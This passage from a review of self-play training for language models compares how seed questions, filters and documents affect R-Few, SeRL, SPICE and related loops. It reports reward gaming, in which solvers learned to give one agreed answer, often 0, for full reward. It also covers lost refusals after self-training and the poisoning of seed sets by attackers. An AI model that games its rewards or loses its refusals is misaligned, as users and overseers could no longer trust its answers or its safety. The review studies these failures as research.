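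| R-Zero | 67.6 | 36.3 |

Training the proposer matters most, adding 3.0 points in mathematics and 1.5 in general reasoning. (The paper's text gives 1.9 and 1.0, but those figures match the row for the warm-up.)

The version with an untrained proposer still uses the anchors, both in the prompt and in the solver's training. It does slightly better than R-Zero, which trains its proposer but has no anchors, and it keeps about 60% of the full system's gain in mathematics and about three quarters of the gain in general reasoning. Human examples may therefore be a reasonable substitute for training the proposer, although combining the two works better.

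The effect of the warm-up is harder to interpret. It teaches only a format, yet removing it reduces R-Few's 3.4-point lead in mathematics by 1.9 points. R-Zero has no such stage, so some of the lead could come from better formatting. But R-Few needed the warm-up because the anchors made its prompts longer, so the warm-up may just fix a problem that the anchors created.

### What the experiment can't separate

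The human examples could help in two ways. They could steer the proposer towards better questions for the solver to learn from, or the solver could benefit directly from practising on thousands of good questions with reliable answers, as in ordinary training. In the second case, the self-play might add very little.

None of the versions that Yu, Liang and colleagues tested separates these effects. To do so, they would have needed at least three more:

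- The solver trains on the anchors alone, with no self-made questions.
- The proposer sees the anchors, but the solver never trains on them.
- The solver trains on the anchors, but the proposer never sees them.

If the first version scored close to 71 in mathematics, self-play would be mostly unnecessary. If the second version did, the benefit would come from steering, and a developer might need only a few good examples for the prompt. If only the third version did, the number and quality of the anchors would matter more, because the solver would be learning from them directly.

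Ordinary practice on the anchors could plausibly explain a lot of what they add. The solver trains for 100 steps with 512 questions per step, so it sees up to about 51,000 questions. If every anchor passed the filter just once, anchors would make up more than a fifth of that total. Yu, Liang and colleagues do not report the actual share.

R-Few's questions stayed short and varied while R-Zero's grew long, which is some evidence that the human examples also steer the proposer. Training the solver on anchors would affect the proposer's questions only indirectly. But some of the variety may come just from changing the prompt each time.

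### Other ways to use a seed set

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Socratic-Zero* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) also start from a small number of human questions, but use them differently.

| System | Human questions | Source of new questions | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few | about 2,300 or 11,600, with answers | a trained proposer | a vote, plus human answers for the anchors |
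| Multi-Agent Evolve | 967, without answers | a trained proposer | the same model, acting as a judge |
| SeRL | 500, without answers | the solver itself, prompted with examples | a vote |
| Socratic-Zero | 100, plus 1,500 problems for fine-tuning | a much larger model | the same larger model |

### Does the proposer need to see the seed questions?

Multi-Agent Evolve comes closest to making one of the comparisons missing from R-Few. One model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, serves as proposer, solver and judge. The judge gives each question a quality score for clarity and solvability, and scores each answer for correctness. The proposer's reward is the average of the quality score, the question's difficulty for the solver and a formatting score. Questions with a quality score of at least 0.7 out of 1 join a shared pool, from which the solver draws its practice questions.

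In the main experiment, the pool began with 967 questions on mathematics, programming and common sense. Chen, Wang and colleagues varied only how often the proposer saw a question from the pool before writing a new one. These are the averages over 22 tests:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the 967 questions, with answers | 53.87 |
| Proposer never sees a question from the pool | 58.18 |
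| Proposer sees one half of the time | 59.87 |
| Proposer always sees one | 57.11 |

The solver can practise on the seed questions in all three self-play versions, so the differences in their scores come from the proposer's prompt. Showing the proposer an example half the time raised the score by 1.7 points compared with never showing one, while always showing one lowered it by 1.1 points. This suggests that steering the proposer has some value of its own, and that it helps to leave some prompts without an example, as R-Few does.

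Another version began with 16 questions the model had written, and the proposer saw one from the pool half the time. It scored 58.51, so replacing those 16 questions with 967 human ones added only about 1.4 points. When the proposer never saw the human questions, they were no better than the 16 self-made ones.

These differences are small for an experiment with one 3-billion-parameter model, and Chen, Wang and colleagues do not report repeated runs. The pool also fills with the model's own questions during training, so a shrinking share of the examples the proposer sees are human. Removing the judge's quality filter lowered the average by 3.7 points, more than twice what the examples added. Filtering the model's questions therefore seems to have mattered more here than showing it human examples.

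Supervised fine-tuning on the seed questions made the model worse than it was before training, but R-Few's solver learns through reinforcement learning, which can have the opposite effect on the same model. Fang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small Llama model on its own correct solutions lowered its score on 500 competition problems from 47.6 to 44.6, while reinforcement learning with human answers raised it to 49.7. To test whether the seed questions help without self-play, R-Few still needs a comparison that uses reinforcement learning on those questions alone.

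### Seed questions without answers

SeRL is meant for subjects where good questions are scarce and answers are expensive. Fang and colleagues started with a seed set of 500 MATH problems and hid the answers. At every training step, the model writes new questions after reading eight examples, two from the seed set and six that it wrote earlier. The seed questions keep the new ones close to the original subject, while the model's own questions let the set change as the model improves.

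The loop then discards questions that are worded too much like existing ones, are extremely short or long, or refer to things the model can't see, such as images. The model answers each remaining question 16 times, and the loop keeps the question if the most common answer makes up between 20% and 80% of the 16 answers. The most common answer also determines the reward. SeRL never rewards the model for writing good questions, so it has no trained proposer, which was very important in R-Few.

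Fang and colleagues compared SeRL with training on all 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, once with the human answers and once with a vote. One round uses the same number of training steps in each case. These are the averages over five mathematics tests:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 69.3 |
| SeRL, one round | 52.8 | 69.9 |
| SeRL, three rounds | 54.7 | 71.0 |
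| 7,500 human questions with human answers, one round | 53.8 | 69.6 |
| 7,500 human questions with a vote, one round | 54.6 | 70.2 |

After three rounds, SeRL did slightly better than one round of training on 15 times as many human questions with answers, but it had three times as much training by then. After one round, it was a point behind on the Llama model and roughly level on the Qwen model.

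About two thirds of the Llama model's improvement came from one test, TabMWP, which consists of questions about tables. The model's score on it rose from 46.4 to 68.4 in the first round. A gain that large and quick probably comes more from learning to handle the format than from getting better at mathematics.

The last row of the table shows that the human answers added nothing, since the vote did at least as well on the same questions. The human questions did help a little, as one round on all 7,500 beat one round of SeRL by 1.7 points on the Llama model and 0.3 on the Qwen model. If this held for R-Few, most of the value of its anchors would come from their questions. But votes may be unusually reliable on MATH, since Fang and colleagues note that the Qwen model had already had extensive training on this kind of data. In R-Zero, more than a third of the votes were wrong by the third round,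 and human answers would help more in a loop like that.

Even with the 500 seed questions, the Llama model's accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps when Fang and colleagues removed the difficulty filter, though its average reward kept rising. Its score on ASDiv, a set of elementary word problems, fell from 84.6 before training to 1.5. The model had learned to give 0 as its final answer, even when its reasoning had reached the right answer. If all 16 answers are 0, the vote is unanimous and each earns the full reward. The filter prevents this by discarding questions on which the answers agree too much. It also discards those on which they agree too little.

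With the filter, SeRL's scores levelled off in rounds four to six, without the decline seen in R-Zero. Fang and colleagues think the accuracy of the vote limits the model's scores, because training teaches the model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise reach by voting. That accuracy did not keep rising, so there was little left to gain. It is unclear whether the seed questions prevented a decline, because SeRL has no version without them and differs from R-Zero in its models and training algorithm.

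SeRL also worked outside mathematics. Starting from 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it raised the Llama model's score on that test from 53.4 to 56.9, compared with 57.2 after training on 10,200 questions with human answers. The questions are multiple-choice, so the model can still vote on the answers.

### A hundred questions and a large teacher

Socratic-Zero has the smallest seed set of the four, with 100 problems from MATH. Wang, Jiao and colleagues chose them to cover seven areas of mathematics and a variety of solution methods, and the base model could solve each one in 10% to 70% of its attempts.

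The solver, usually Qwen3-8B-Base, tries each problem eight times, and a fixed teacher, Qwen3-235B, marks the answers. When the solver makes a mistake, the teacher writes a new problem aimed at that mistake, along with a solution. If the solver gets a problem right every time, the teacher writes a harder version. The solver learns through DPO, with its correct solutions as the preferred ones. If all eight attempts fail, the teacher's solution is the preferred one.

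The new problems are sometimes similar to the old ones. In one example, the original problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 10! + 6 and 11! + 14, and the teacher's version uses 12! + 8 and 13! + 26 instead. Both can be solved by multiplying the first number by 11 in the original, or 13 in the new version, and subtracting the result from the second number, and both answers are 2.

After three stages, the solver's average score on seven mathematics tests had risen from 35.9 to 56.1, a gain of 20.2 points. Earlier ways of generating training data scored about 41, so the solver's lead over them was about 15 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 20.2.

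That starting score already reflected more human help than the 100 seed problems. Wang, Jiao and colleagues had first fine-tuned every solver on 1,500 problems of the highest difficulty level, which raised the average from 29.9 to 35.9. When they ran the loop without this stage, the solver's score on the 2024 AIME rose only from 9.6 to 12.0, compared with 28.0 when fine-tuning came first. The 100 seed problems were therefore far from enough to produce the main result on their own, even with a very strong teacher.

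Socratic-Zero is closer to learning from a tutor than to self-play, although the paper's title includes "data-free". The teacher has about 29 times as many parameters as the solver, and it supplies the new problems, their solutions and the marks. The solver can therefore learn things from the teacher that are in neither the seed set nor the solver's own weights. Wang, Jiao and colleagues did not vary the seed set or run the loop with the solver as its own teacher, so their results don't measure what the 100 human problems added.

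## Do human examples narrow exploration, and do they give developers control?

R-Few's human examples seem to raise test scores, but a seed set also affects which questions a loop explores. It may limit the model to questions similar to those people already know how to ask. It may also let developers decide what the model learns. Yu, Liang and colleagues argue that this makes R-Few more controllable than a data-free loop.

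### Questions that stay new and learnable

Ideally, a self-play loop would never run out of useful questions. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system like this open-ended. Their definition depends on an observer, who sees the system's outputs in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

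- Novelty: for any t and any later T, some even later output T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose someone reads 100 of a loop's questions, then predicts question 200 with an error of 3 and question 300 with an error of 4. Question 300 is harder to predict, so the loop is still producing something new. If reading another 50 questions cuts the error on question 200 to 2.5, the questions also follow a pattern the reader can learn.

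Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show why both conditions matter. A viewer watching only random static soon learns that every picture is random, and then has nothing new to learn. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary channels, each one is new, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next. Self-play loops can fail in similar ways. R-Zero produced hundreds of near-identical polynomial problems, which were learnable but no longer new. If a loop instead produced questions that were each garbled differently, they would all be new, but the model couldn't learn from them.

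The answer also depends on the observer. A mouse could find a series of aircraft designs novel but couldn't learn from them, an engineering student could do both, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. Similarly, a strong solver might learn nothing from a seed set that helps a weak one learn a lot.

By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended within Go, because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. Generating tasks automatically is not enough to keep a system open-ended forever. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variations, showed little that was new after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of tasks and the size of the agent's network.

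### Could human examples hold a model back?

Zhao and colleagues give the main argument against relying on human tasks. If AI systems come to surpass people, they may have little left to learn from tasks that people set. A system that learns only from such tasks would then stop improving, however much computing power it had. People also have to write more and harder questions as models improve, which may become impractical well before AI surpasses people.

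The argument that human examples narrow exploration is strongest against training that copies human answers. In Go, the network trained to imitate experts ended up weaker than the one trained by self-play. But self-improvement loops with seed sets mostly use human examples as a starting point for new questions, and reward the solver for reaching the right answer by any method. The proposer can still write harder questions than the human examples in its prompt.

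A seed set would impose a tighter limit if the loop rewarded questions for resembling it, as the Align term described for R-Few would.

The models tested so far show little sign of a ceiling on what they can learn from human-written questions. Zhao and colleagues compared Absolute Zero with SimpleRL-Zoo, which trains on human mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B. SimpleRL-Zoo raised the overall score from 16.0 to 20.5, and Absolute Zero raised it to 19.2, so a model of this size could still learn plenty from human questions. The ceiling could matter sooner for the strongest current models, because it is much more difficult to write questions that are hard for them.

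Hughes and colleagues' paper on open-endedness, which Zhao and colleagues cite in support of their argument, also gives a reason to want human guidance. Hughes and colleagues write that in a field as broad as mathematics, an unguided system might spend its time on obscure theorems that nobody needs. They think models trained on human text can help because such models have learned something about what people find interesting. Some narrowing of exploration may therefore be useful if it rules out questions that aren't worth asking.

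### Can a loop amplify the biases of its seed set?

Yu, Mou and colleagues make a different argument, that seed examples can narrow the range of questions for both weak and strong models. A proposer tends to extend whatever pattern it sees in the seed set. If most of the examples are short algebra problems, it will probably write more of them. Some of these earn high rewards early on, so training makes that kind of question more common and the range shrinks. A small imbalance in the seed set could therefore grow much larger in the training data.

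This might go unnoticed for a while, because scores on standard tests may not fall right away. Yu, Mou and colleagues consider detecting it an open problem. They suggest tracking how varied the questions are and showing the proposer more of the seed pool when variety falls, but they haven't tested this in a training loop.

Multi-Agent Evolve scored lower when the proposer always saw an example. This is consistent with the argument that examples narrow exploration, but a test score doesn't measure how varied the questions were.

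A data-free loop has the same problem, because its proposer starts with biases from pretraining. The bias in a seed set is much easier to inspect than the bias from pretraining. A developer can read 500 questions, notice that 300 are algebra, and replace some, but cannot do the same for a pretraining corpus of trillions of words.

### Can human examples widen the range of questions?

Yu, Mou and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests seeds can add variety. They had language models write 1,000 queries under each of several conditions, some with no seed data and others with the 175 human-written tasks from Self-Instruct. They then used the Vendi score to measure how much the queries varied in meaning.

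This score, the effective number of different items in a set, starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of items, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Dividing the table by the number of items and finding its eigenvalues, λ, gives a list of shares that add up to 1. The score is then:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If 1,000 queries form 12 equal groups, with identical queries in each group and nothing in common between groups, every share is 1/12 and the score is 12. Uneven group sizes lower the score, so two groups with 90% and 10% of the queries score only about 1.4. Partial similarity also lowers it, and two queries with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 kinds. A score of 12 therefore doesn't mean that the queries cover exactly 12 topics.

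These are the scores that Yu, Mou and colleagues report:

| Set of queries | Number of queries | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no seeds | 1,000 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4, no seeds | 1,000 | 12.0 |
| The human-written seed pool itself | 175 | 20.0 |
| Prompting with the whole seed pool | 1,000 | 29.1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2, also run without seeds, scored lower than the two models in the table. Even the best model without seeds wrote less varied queries than people had, although it wrote almost six times as many. Prompting with the whole pool produced more than twice the variety of any model without seeds.

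It also gave more variety than the pool itself, but some of the difference between 20.0 and 29.1 may come from the number of queries, because a set of 1,000 has room for more kinds than a set of 175.

How the seeds were used mattered a lot. Yu, Mou and colleagues also tried two other methods, showing the model a few examples at a time and having it rewrite a single example into something new. Both stayed closer to the original pool's variety. R-Few and SeRL show only a few examples at a time, so the figure of 29.1 probably overstates what their seed sets add.

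Giving the model a topic produced a result in between. Yu, Mou and colleagues count this as a way of using seeds, but it requires no example tasks. A developer might therefore get some of the extra variety from a good list of topics.

The biggest limitation is that this experiment involved no training. The models wrote each set of queries without a solver, a reward or any change to their weights, so the scores describe only where a loop might start. A proposer could begin with a wide range of queries and still narrow it over several rounds, as Yu, Mou and colleagues themselves warn. The score also doesn't measure quality, so an impossible request adds as much variety as a good one. A better test would run the same loop with and without seeds, remove the faulty questions, and measure the variety of the rest after each round.

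R-Few comes closest to such a test, because its questions kept their variety during training while R-Zero's didn't, but that comparison counted word pairs instead of meanings. A data-free Absolute Zero run provides some evidence on the other side. Zhao and colleagues compared the structure of each new program with the earlier programs in its prompt, and measured how rarely each answer had come up before. Both measures of variety rose during training. But the programs also became more complex, and longer programs usually differ in more places, so growth in size could explain part of the rise in structural variety.

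### Steering the model towards a subject

A wide range of questions is useful only if it includes what the developer wants the model to learn. Hughes and colleagues regard steering as an unsolved problem for open-ended systems, which often have no clear objective to adjust and are unpredictable by design. They want methods that direct these systems without stopping them from finding new things.

Yu, Liang and colleagues tested whether human examples give developers control over which subjects a model improves in. Using the subject labels in WebInstruct, the source of R-Few's anchors, they drew anchors from one subject at a time, trained a model with each set, and tested the models on the different subjects in MMLU-Pro. Anchors usually helped most with their own subject, though mathematics anchors also helped with many others. The links between mathematics and physics, and between business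 and economics, were especially close.

The researchers conclude that developers can steer a model's growth by choosing its examples, and can keep it from drifting into unrelated areas. The results support the first claim better than the second, because the researchers report only the solver's test scores. Physics examples might improve physics scores most even if the proposer still wrote many questions about other subjects. To show that the examples kept the proposer on physics, the researchers would need to sort its questions by subject.

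As with R-Few's main results, much of the improvement could come from the solver training directly on the anchors. Developers would still have some control, but they could get the same control from a conventional dataset without self-play.

Developers can also choose a subject without using examples. R-Zero's prompt specifies mathematics, and its proposer writes mathematics problems. Examples should be more useful when the goal is hard to describe, such as the style and level of a particular medical exam. SeRL's medical questions did help with such an exam, but Fang and colleagues didn't compare them with a written description of the exam.

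A seed set can also give control to an attacker. Yu, Mou and colleagues warn that a few harmful examples slipped into the set could have a disproportionate influence, because the loop may build on them round after round. The risk is greater when the examples come from the web, as R-Few's do, than when the developers write them.

### Control over topics, correctness and values

A developer may want to control which topics a model practises, whether its answers stay correct, or whether it keeps values such as its willingness to refuse dangerous requests. The subject experiment provides evidence about topics, but a model can stay on topic and still learn wrong answers, or answer correctly and still become more willing to help with a crime.

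Human examples haven't been shown to give much control over correctness. R-Few still relies on the vote to label the proposer's own questions. Yu, Liang and colleagues describe R-Few as reducing drift, but a short, original question can still have a wrong pseudo-label. They don't report how many of R-Few's pseudo-labels were right, which they could have checked against the Gemini answers they used to measure difficulty.

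Good examples might still help indirectly by making questions clearer, which should lead to fewer split or mistaken votes. Testing this would take only a few hundred questions from each round.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Control over values became a concern partly because of a passage that Llama-3.1-8B wrote while Zhao and colleagues were training it with Absolute Zero. The model occasionally produced reasoning that worried them, which they call the "uh-oh moment". In the one example they print, from step 132 of training, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

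Yu, Mou and colleagues quote the model's line about outsmarting humans as an example of unsafe reasoning, but they leave out the part about designing a puzzle. The line sounds less sinister in context. The model was acting as the proposer, and its reasoning had just called for a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be extremely hard to work out. The people and machines to be outsmarted were the ones who would try to solve the puzzle.

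Zhao and colleagues had also told the model to do something very similar. Their prompt for the proposer asks for a program that requires deep reasoning, says that a "test subject" will try to solve it, and describes the task as an IQ test. The reward also favours puzzles that the solver usually gets wrong. The remark about "less intelligent humans" is odd, but the proposer was meant to try to outwit the solver.

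One passage shows very little about what the model would do. Zhao and colleagues say they saw several such cases, but they don't say how many, or whether the model wrote similar things before training. They also don't report any harmful behaviour that followed. They conclude only that a loop that needs no human tasks still needs human oversight. To find out whether self-play changes a model's values, researchers need to test the model on many requests before and after training.

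### How safety changes after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They compared four models that Zhao and colleagues had trained with Absolute Zero, each with 7 or 14 billion parameters, with the same models before that training. The tests included 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and more than 21,000 from SALAD-Bench. All four models gave a smaller share of safe responses after training. The two code models also refused fewer of 160 requests to write malicious programs.

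To see when the change happened, Shao, Ren and colleagues repeated the training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. Safety fell gradually, and no single step seemed responsible.

The result is a little hard to interpret because these models started as base models, which had not had the usual training to be helpful and harmless assistants. A base model may respond to a harmful request by rambling, which a safety test can count as safe because it does no harm. If self-play makes the model better at doing what it is asked, its safety score can fall even though it was never really refusing.

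*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) avoided most of this problem by starting with three models that already refused harmful requests reliably. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and had 1 to 4 billion parameters. Liu, Fu and Ho trained them for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with another self-training method, EVOL-RL. Refusal rates on a set of 520 harmful requests fell from 96–99% to 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps.

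A drop of about 25 points in three families of models is unlikely to be chance, but the self-made questions may not have caused it. *SEABench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that improve themselves, criticises the work of Shao, Ren and colleagues for comparing overall safety before and after training without tracing particular failures to the self-improvement. It also notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A useful control would be to train the same models for as long on human-written problems. If refusals fell just as much, the cause would be the extra training, not the lack of human data.

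Shao, Ren and colleagues found that safety fell even when the self-made data contained nothing openly harmful. They suggest that safety training may be shallow and easily undone, and that constant practice at completing tasks makes a model give less weight to anything else. Safety could also fall if the proposer learned to write harmful requests. It could earn a high reward for a request that the solver refused half the time, and training could then weaken the refusals.

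Other kinds of self-improving system show similar changes. SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising on its own failures, avoided phishing sites and refused harmful instructions before this training but not after it. Such changes can also happen without changing the weights. When Shao, Ren and colleagues gave a large coding agent a memory of strategies from its earlier work, its refusal rate on malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe even when their stored experience came from harmless tasks, because that experience encouraged them to carry tasks out.

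### Would a seed set protect a model's values?

None of these studies compares a data-free loop with one that uses human examples, and Yu, Liang and colleagues report no safety tests for R-Few. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a seed set prevents the loss of safety.

The closest evidence comes from AgentGen, a system that creates simulated environments and practice tasks for an agent. In the recommended method, the model is shown fragments of text from a varied corpus when it creates the environments. Shao, Ren and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also became less safe after AgentGen training. This suggests that outside text in the prompt is not enough to keep a model safe. But it is weak evidence about seed sets, because the text fragments are not example tasks and there was no comparison version without them.

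An ordinary seed set of mathematics problems probably wouldn't give developers much control, because it shows a model how to solve problems but not when to refuse requests. If harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals, a few thousand harmless problems written by people could do the same.

Examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals might work better. Shao, Ren and colleagues note that self-improving systems give developers few chances to add safety data during training, and a seed set could provide one. When they instead added a short round of safety training at the end, one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-play. Adding safety examples throughout the loop might prevent some of the damage.

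However, R-Few's filter would make it harder to protect refusals, because it drops questions with a pass rate above 0.7. If a model refuses a harmful request in all eight attempts, its pass rate is 1 and the loop discards the example. The example would return only after the model had started complying in at least three of eight attempts. A developer would need to exempt these examples from the filter. GRPO would still provide no training signal while all eight answers were refusals, so the developer would also need a different kind of training, such as supervised fine-tuning.

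Liu, Fu and Ho preserve a model's refusals without adding examples to the self-training loop. Before training, they use 1,429 harmful prompts to find the internal features, less than 2% of the total, that make the model refuse. During training, they penalise changes to those features only. They report that this preserves safety better than rewarding safe answers, with little loss of ability. The method still depends on a small outside dataset, but that dataset is not part of the proposer's input.

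## Can something other than human examples keep the loop on track?

A developer without human examples can still use something outside the model to guide the loop. It might supply the tasks, supply the answers, or filter out bad tasks before the solver trains on them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared outside answers with an outside filter and found that the filter was decisive.

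### Checking the answers or filtering the tasks?

Their loop trains Qwen3-4B-Base on Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. It starts with a pool of 32 seed tasks. The filter admits a new task to the pool only if its program runs twice without error and gives the same output both times. Without the filter, any task in the right format gets in.

Pu and colleagues also varied the rewards. The solver answers each task 16 times and is rewarded either for matching the interpreter's output or only for agreement among its answers. Under the agreement reward, an answer given 12 times earns 12/16, or 0.75, even if it is wrong. The proposer earns more for tasks with a lower pass rate, which is measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer claimed.

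To see whether quirks of Python affected the results, they repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language. This is how it ended up:

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | interpreter | interpreter | 71% | 61% |
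| On | agreement | interpreter | 67% | 63% |
| On | agreement | own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | interpreter | interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | interpreter | own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | agreement | interpreter | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | agreement | own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

Every loop with the filter improved. Every Python loop without it fell to almost zero, even when the solver's reward came from the interpreter.

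The Python loops failed in two ways. When the reward depended on agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps its reward was close to the maximum while its accuracy was close to zero. When the reward came from the interpreter, the pool filled with programs that had several possible outputs, for example because the output depended on the order in which Python happened to list a set. The recorded answer was only one of those outputs, so the solver could learn little from it. The tiny language has no such programs, so accuracy there stayed near its starting level when the interpreter supplied the answers.

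With the filter on, replacing the interpreter's answers with the model's most common answer lowered the Python score by only 4 points. The most common answer is apparently a good enough guide if every task has one definite answer. Some of the rise from 14% may be due to better formatting. This result is less helpful for mathematics problems written in words, because an interpreter can't run them twice to check that they make sense.

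Pu and colleagues also describe a paradox in which, with the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, accuracy collapsed faster when the proposer's reward came from the interpreter. They think this proposer writes cleaner programs, which let the solver settle on a shared answer sooner. But this may not be a general rule, because both versions ended near zero in Python, and in the tiny language the proposer with the interpreter did better (38% compared with 18%).

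### How leaky can the filter be?

A real filter will make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the failed programs through. They used the version in which both rewards came from the model itself.

| Failed programs admitted | Accuracy on Python output prediction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training tasks had already widened from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, the average over a broader mix of tests was still above its starting value (32.9% compared with 31.3%), so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed the collapse.

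These percentages are the share of failing programs that get through, not the share of bad tasks in the pool. If half of the proposer's programs fail and 40% of those failures get through, 29% of admitted tasks are bad (20 of every 70).

Self-play seems less tolerant of such errors than ordinary training. For a fixed set of questions, a theoretical result that Pu and colleagues cite says noisy checking turns harmful when this number falls below zero:

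J = share of valid items accepted − share of invalid items accepted

A 40% leak gives a J of 0.6, which should be safe. Pu and colleagues suggest that bad tasks do more damage in self-play because they also change what the proposer writes next.

One result makes the exact threshold doubtful. When the 5% leak began at step 150, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% without a leak. It is strange that a later leak did much more harm than one present from the start, and the results may vary a lot from run to run.

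Even a perfect filter didn't keep the model improving. Most of the learning happened in the first 160 steps, and late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mainly because the rest were the wrong difficulty for the solver. A filter can't supply good tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

### Questions from documents the solver can't see

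Documents are another source of new material. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects, with no ready-made questions. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer bases each question and its answer on a passage that the solver isn't given.

For example, one passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated a problem about an alien planet whose moon and star are the same sizes as our Moon and Sun and look equally large in the sky. The problem was to find the distance to the star, given that the moon was 374,000 km away. The answer, about 149,600,000 km, is in the passage, but the solver has to work it out from the ratio of the diameters.

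The proposer and solver share the same weights, so the passage is the only information the proposer has that the solver lacks. The passage also brings outside information into the loop, so the limit on what a model can learn from its own output doesn't apply.

The solver answers each question eight times. If *p* is the share of answers that match the document's, the proposer's reward is:

reward = exp(−(*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

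In SPICE, a question earns a reward of 1 when four of its eight answers are right, 0.82 for two or six, 0.37 for one or seven, and 0.04 for none or all. A badly formatted question gets −0.1. R-Zero's reward also peaks when *p* is one half, but its *p* measures agreement among the answers. If seven of the eight answers in SPICE make the same mistake, *p* is at most 1/8, because only correct answers count.

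Liu and colleagues ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero themselves for comparison. These are the averages over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

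SPICE leads on all four models, but 19 of its 44 test scores exactly match the best score among the other methods and the untrained model on the same test. On OctoThinker-8B, this happens on seven of the 11 tests. A few ties would be normal, especially on small tests, but some of these scores are averages over 32 runs, which makes exact ties less likely. The table may contain errors, so the size of SPICE's lead is uncertain.

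A separate experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model compared self-play with and without the documents. The average score was 43.9 with them and 40.7 without them, although the main table gives 44.9 for the full system. Self-play alone added about 5 points, and the documents added about 3 more.

In the R-Few paper's comparison, SPICE averages 51.4 on the smaller Qwen3 model, against 50.7 for R-Few, and 55.4 on the larger model, against 56.7 for R-Few. Yu, Liang and colleagues took SPICE's scores from its own report, so any errors there would also affect this comparison. On these figures, SPICE's corpus, with no human-written questions, does about as well as R-Few's 11,600 human examples.

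Developers can also partly steer which subject the model does better in by choosing the documents. With only mathematical documents, the smaller model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0. With the full mixture, it scored in between on both and had the best overall average.

A document does not guarantee a good question, though. The proposer can misread the passage or leave out a condition, and the passage itself can be wrong. SPICE has no separate check that the question leads to the document's answer. If the question doesn't, the solver will usually fail and the proposer will get little reward, but the solver can still train on that question.

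### Hidden marking criteria

SPICE needs short answers that a program can compare. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to tasks such as planning, summarising and writing, which have many good answers.

The proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia article. A frozen copy of the starting model, which acts as the judge, reads the same article and writes a list of marking criteria. For example, if the article says that a strike delayed a bridge and that the city paid for the bridge with bonds, the task might be to explain why the bridge took so long and who paid for it, and the criteria would require the strike and the bonds. The solver isn't given the article or the criteria, so it has to search for the facts. Its score is the share of criteria its answer meets, and the proposer's reward is highest when the solver's average score is one half.

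Kwan and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 curated prompts, for which the marking criteria came from stronger models. These are the averages over eight open-ended tests:

| Model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

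The two methods did about equally well. Both gains probably come partly from learning how to search, which Kwan and colleagues say the models picked up in the first round. SCOPE's gains after that round were 3.9, 3.4 and 2.7 points.

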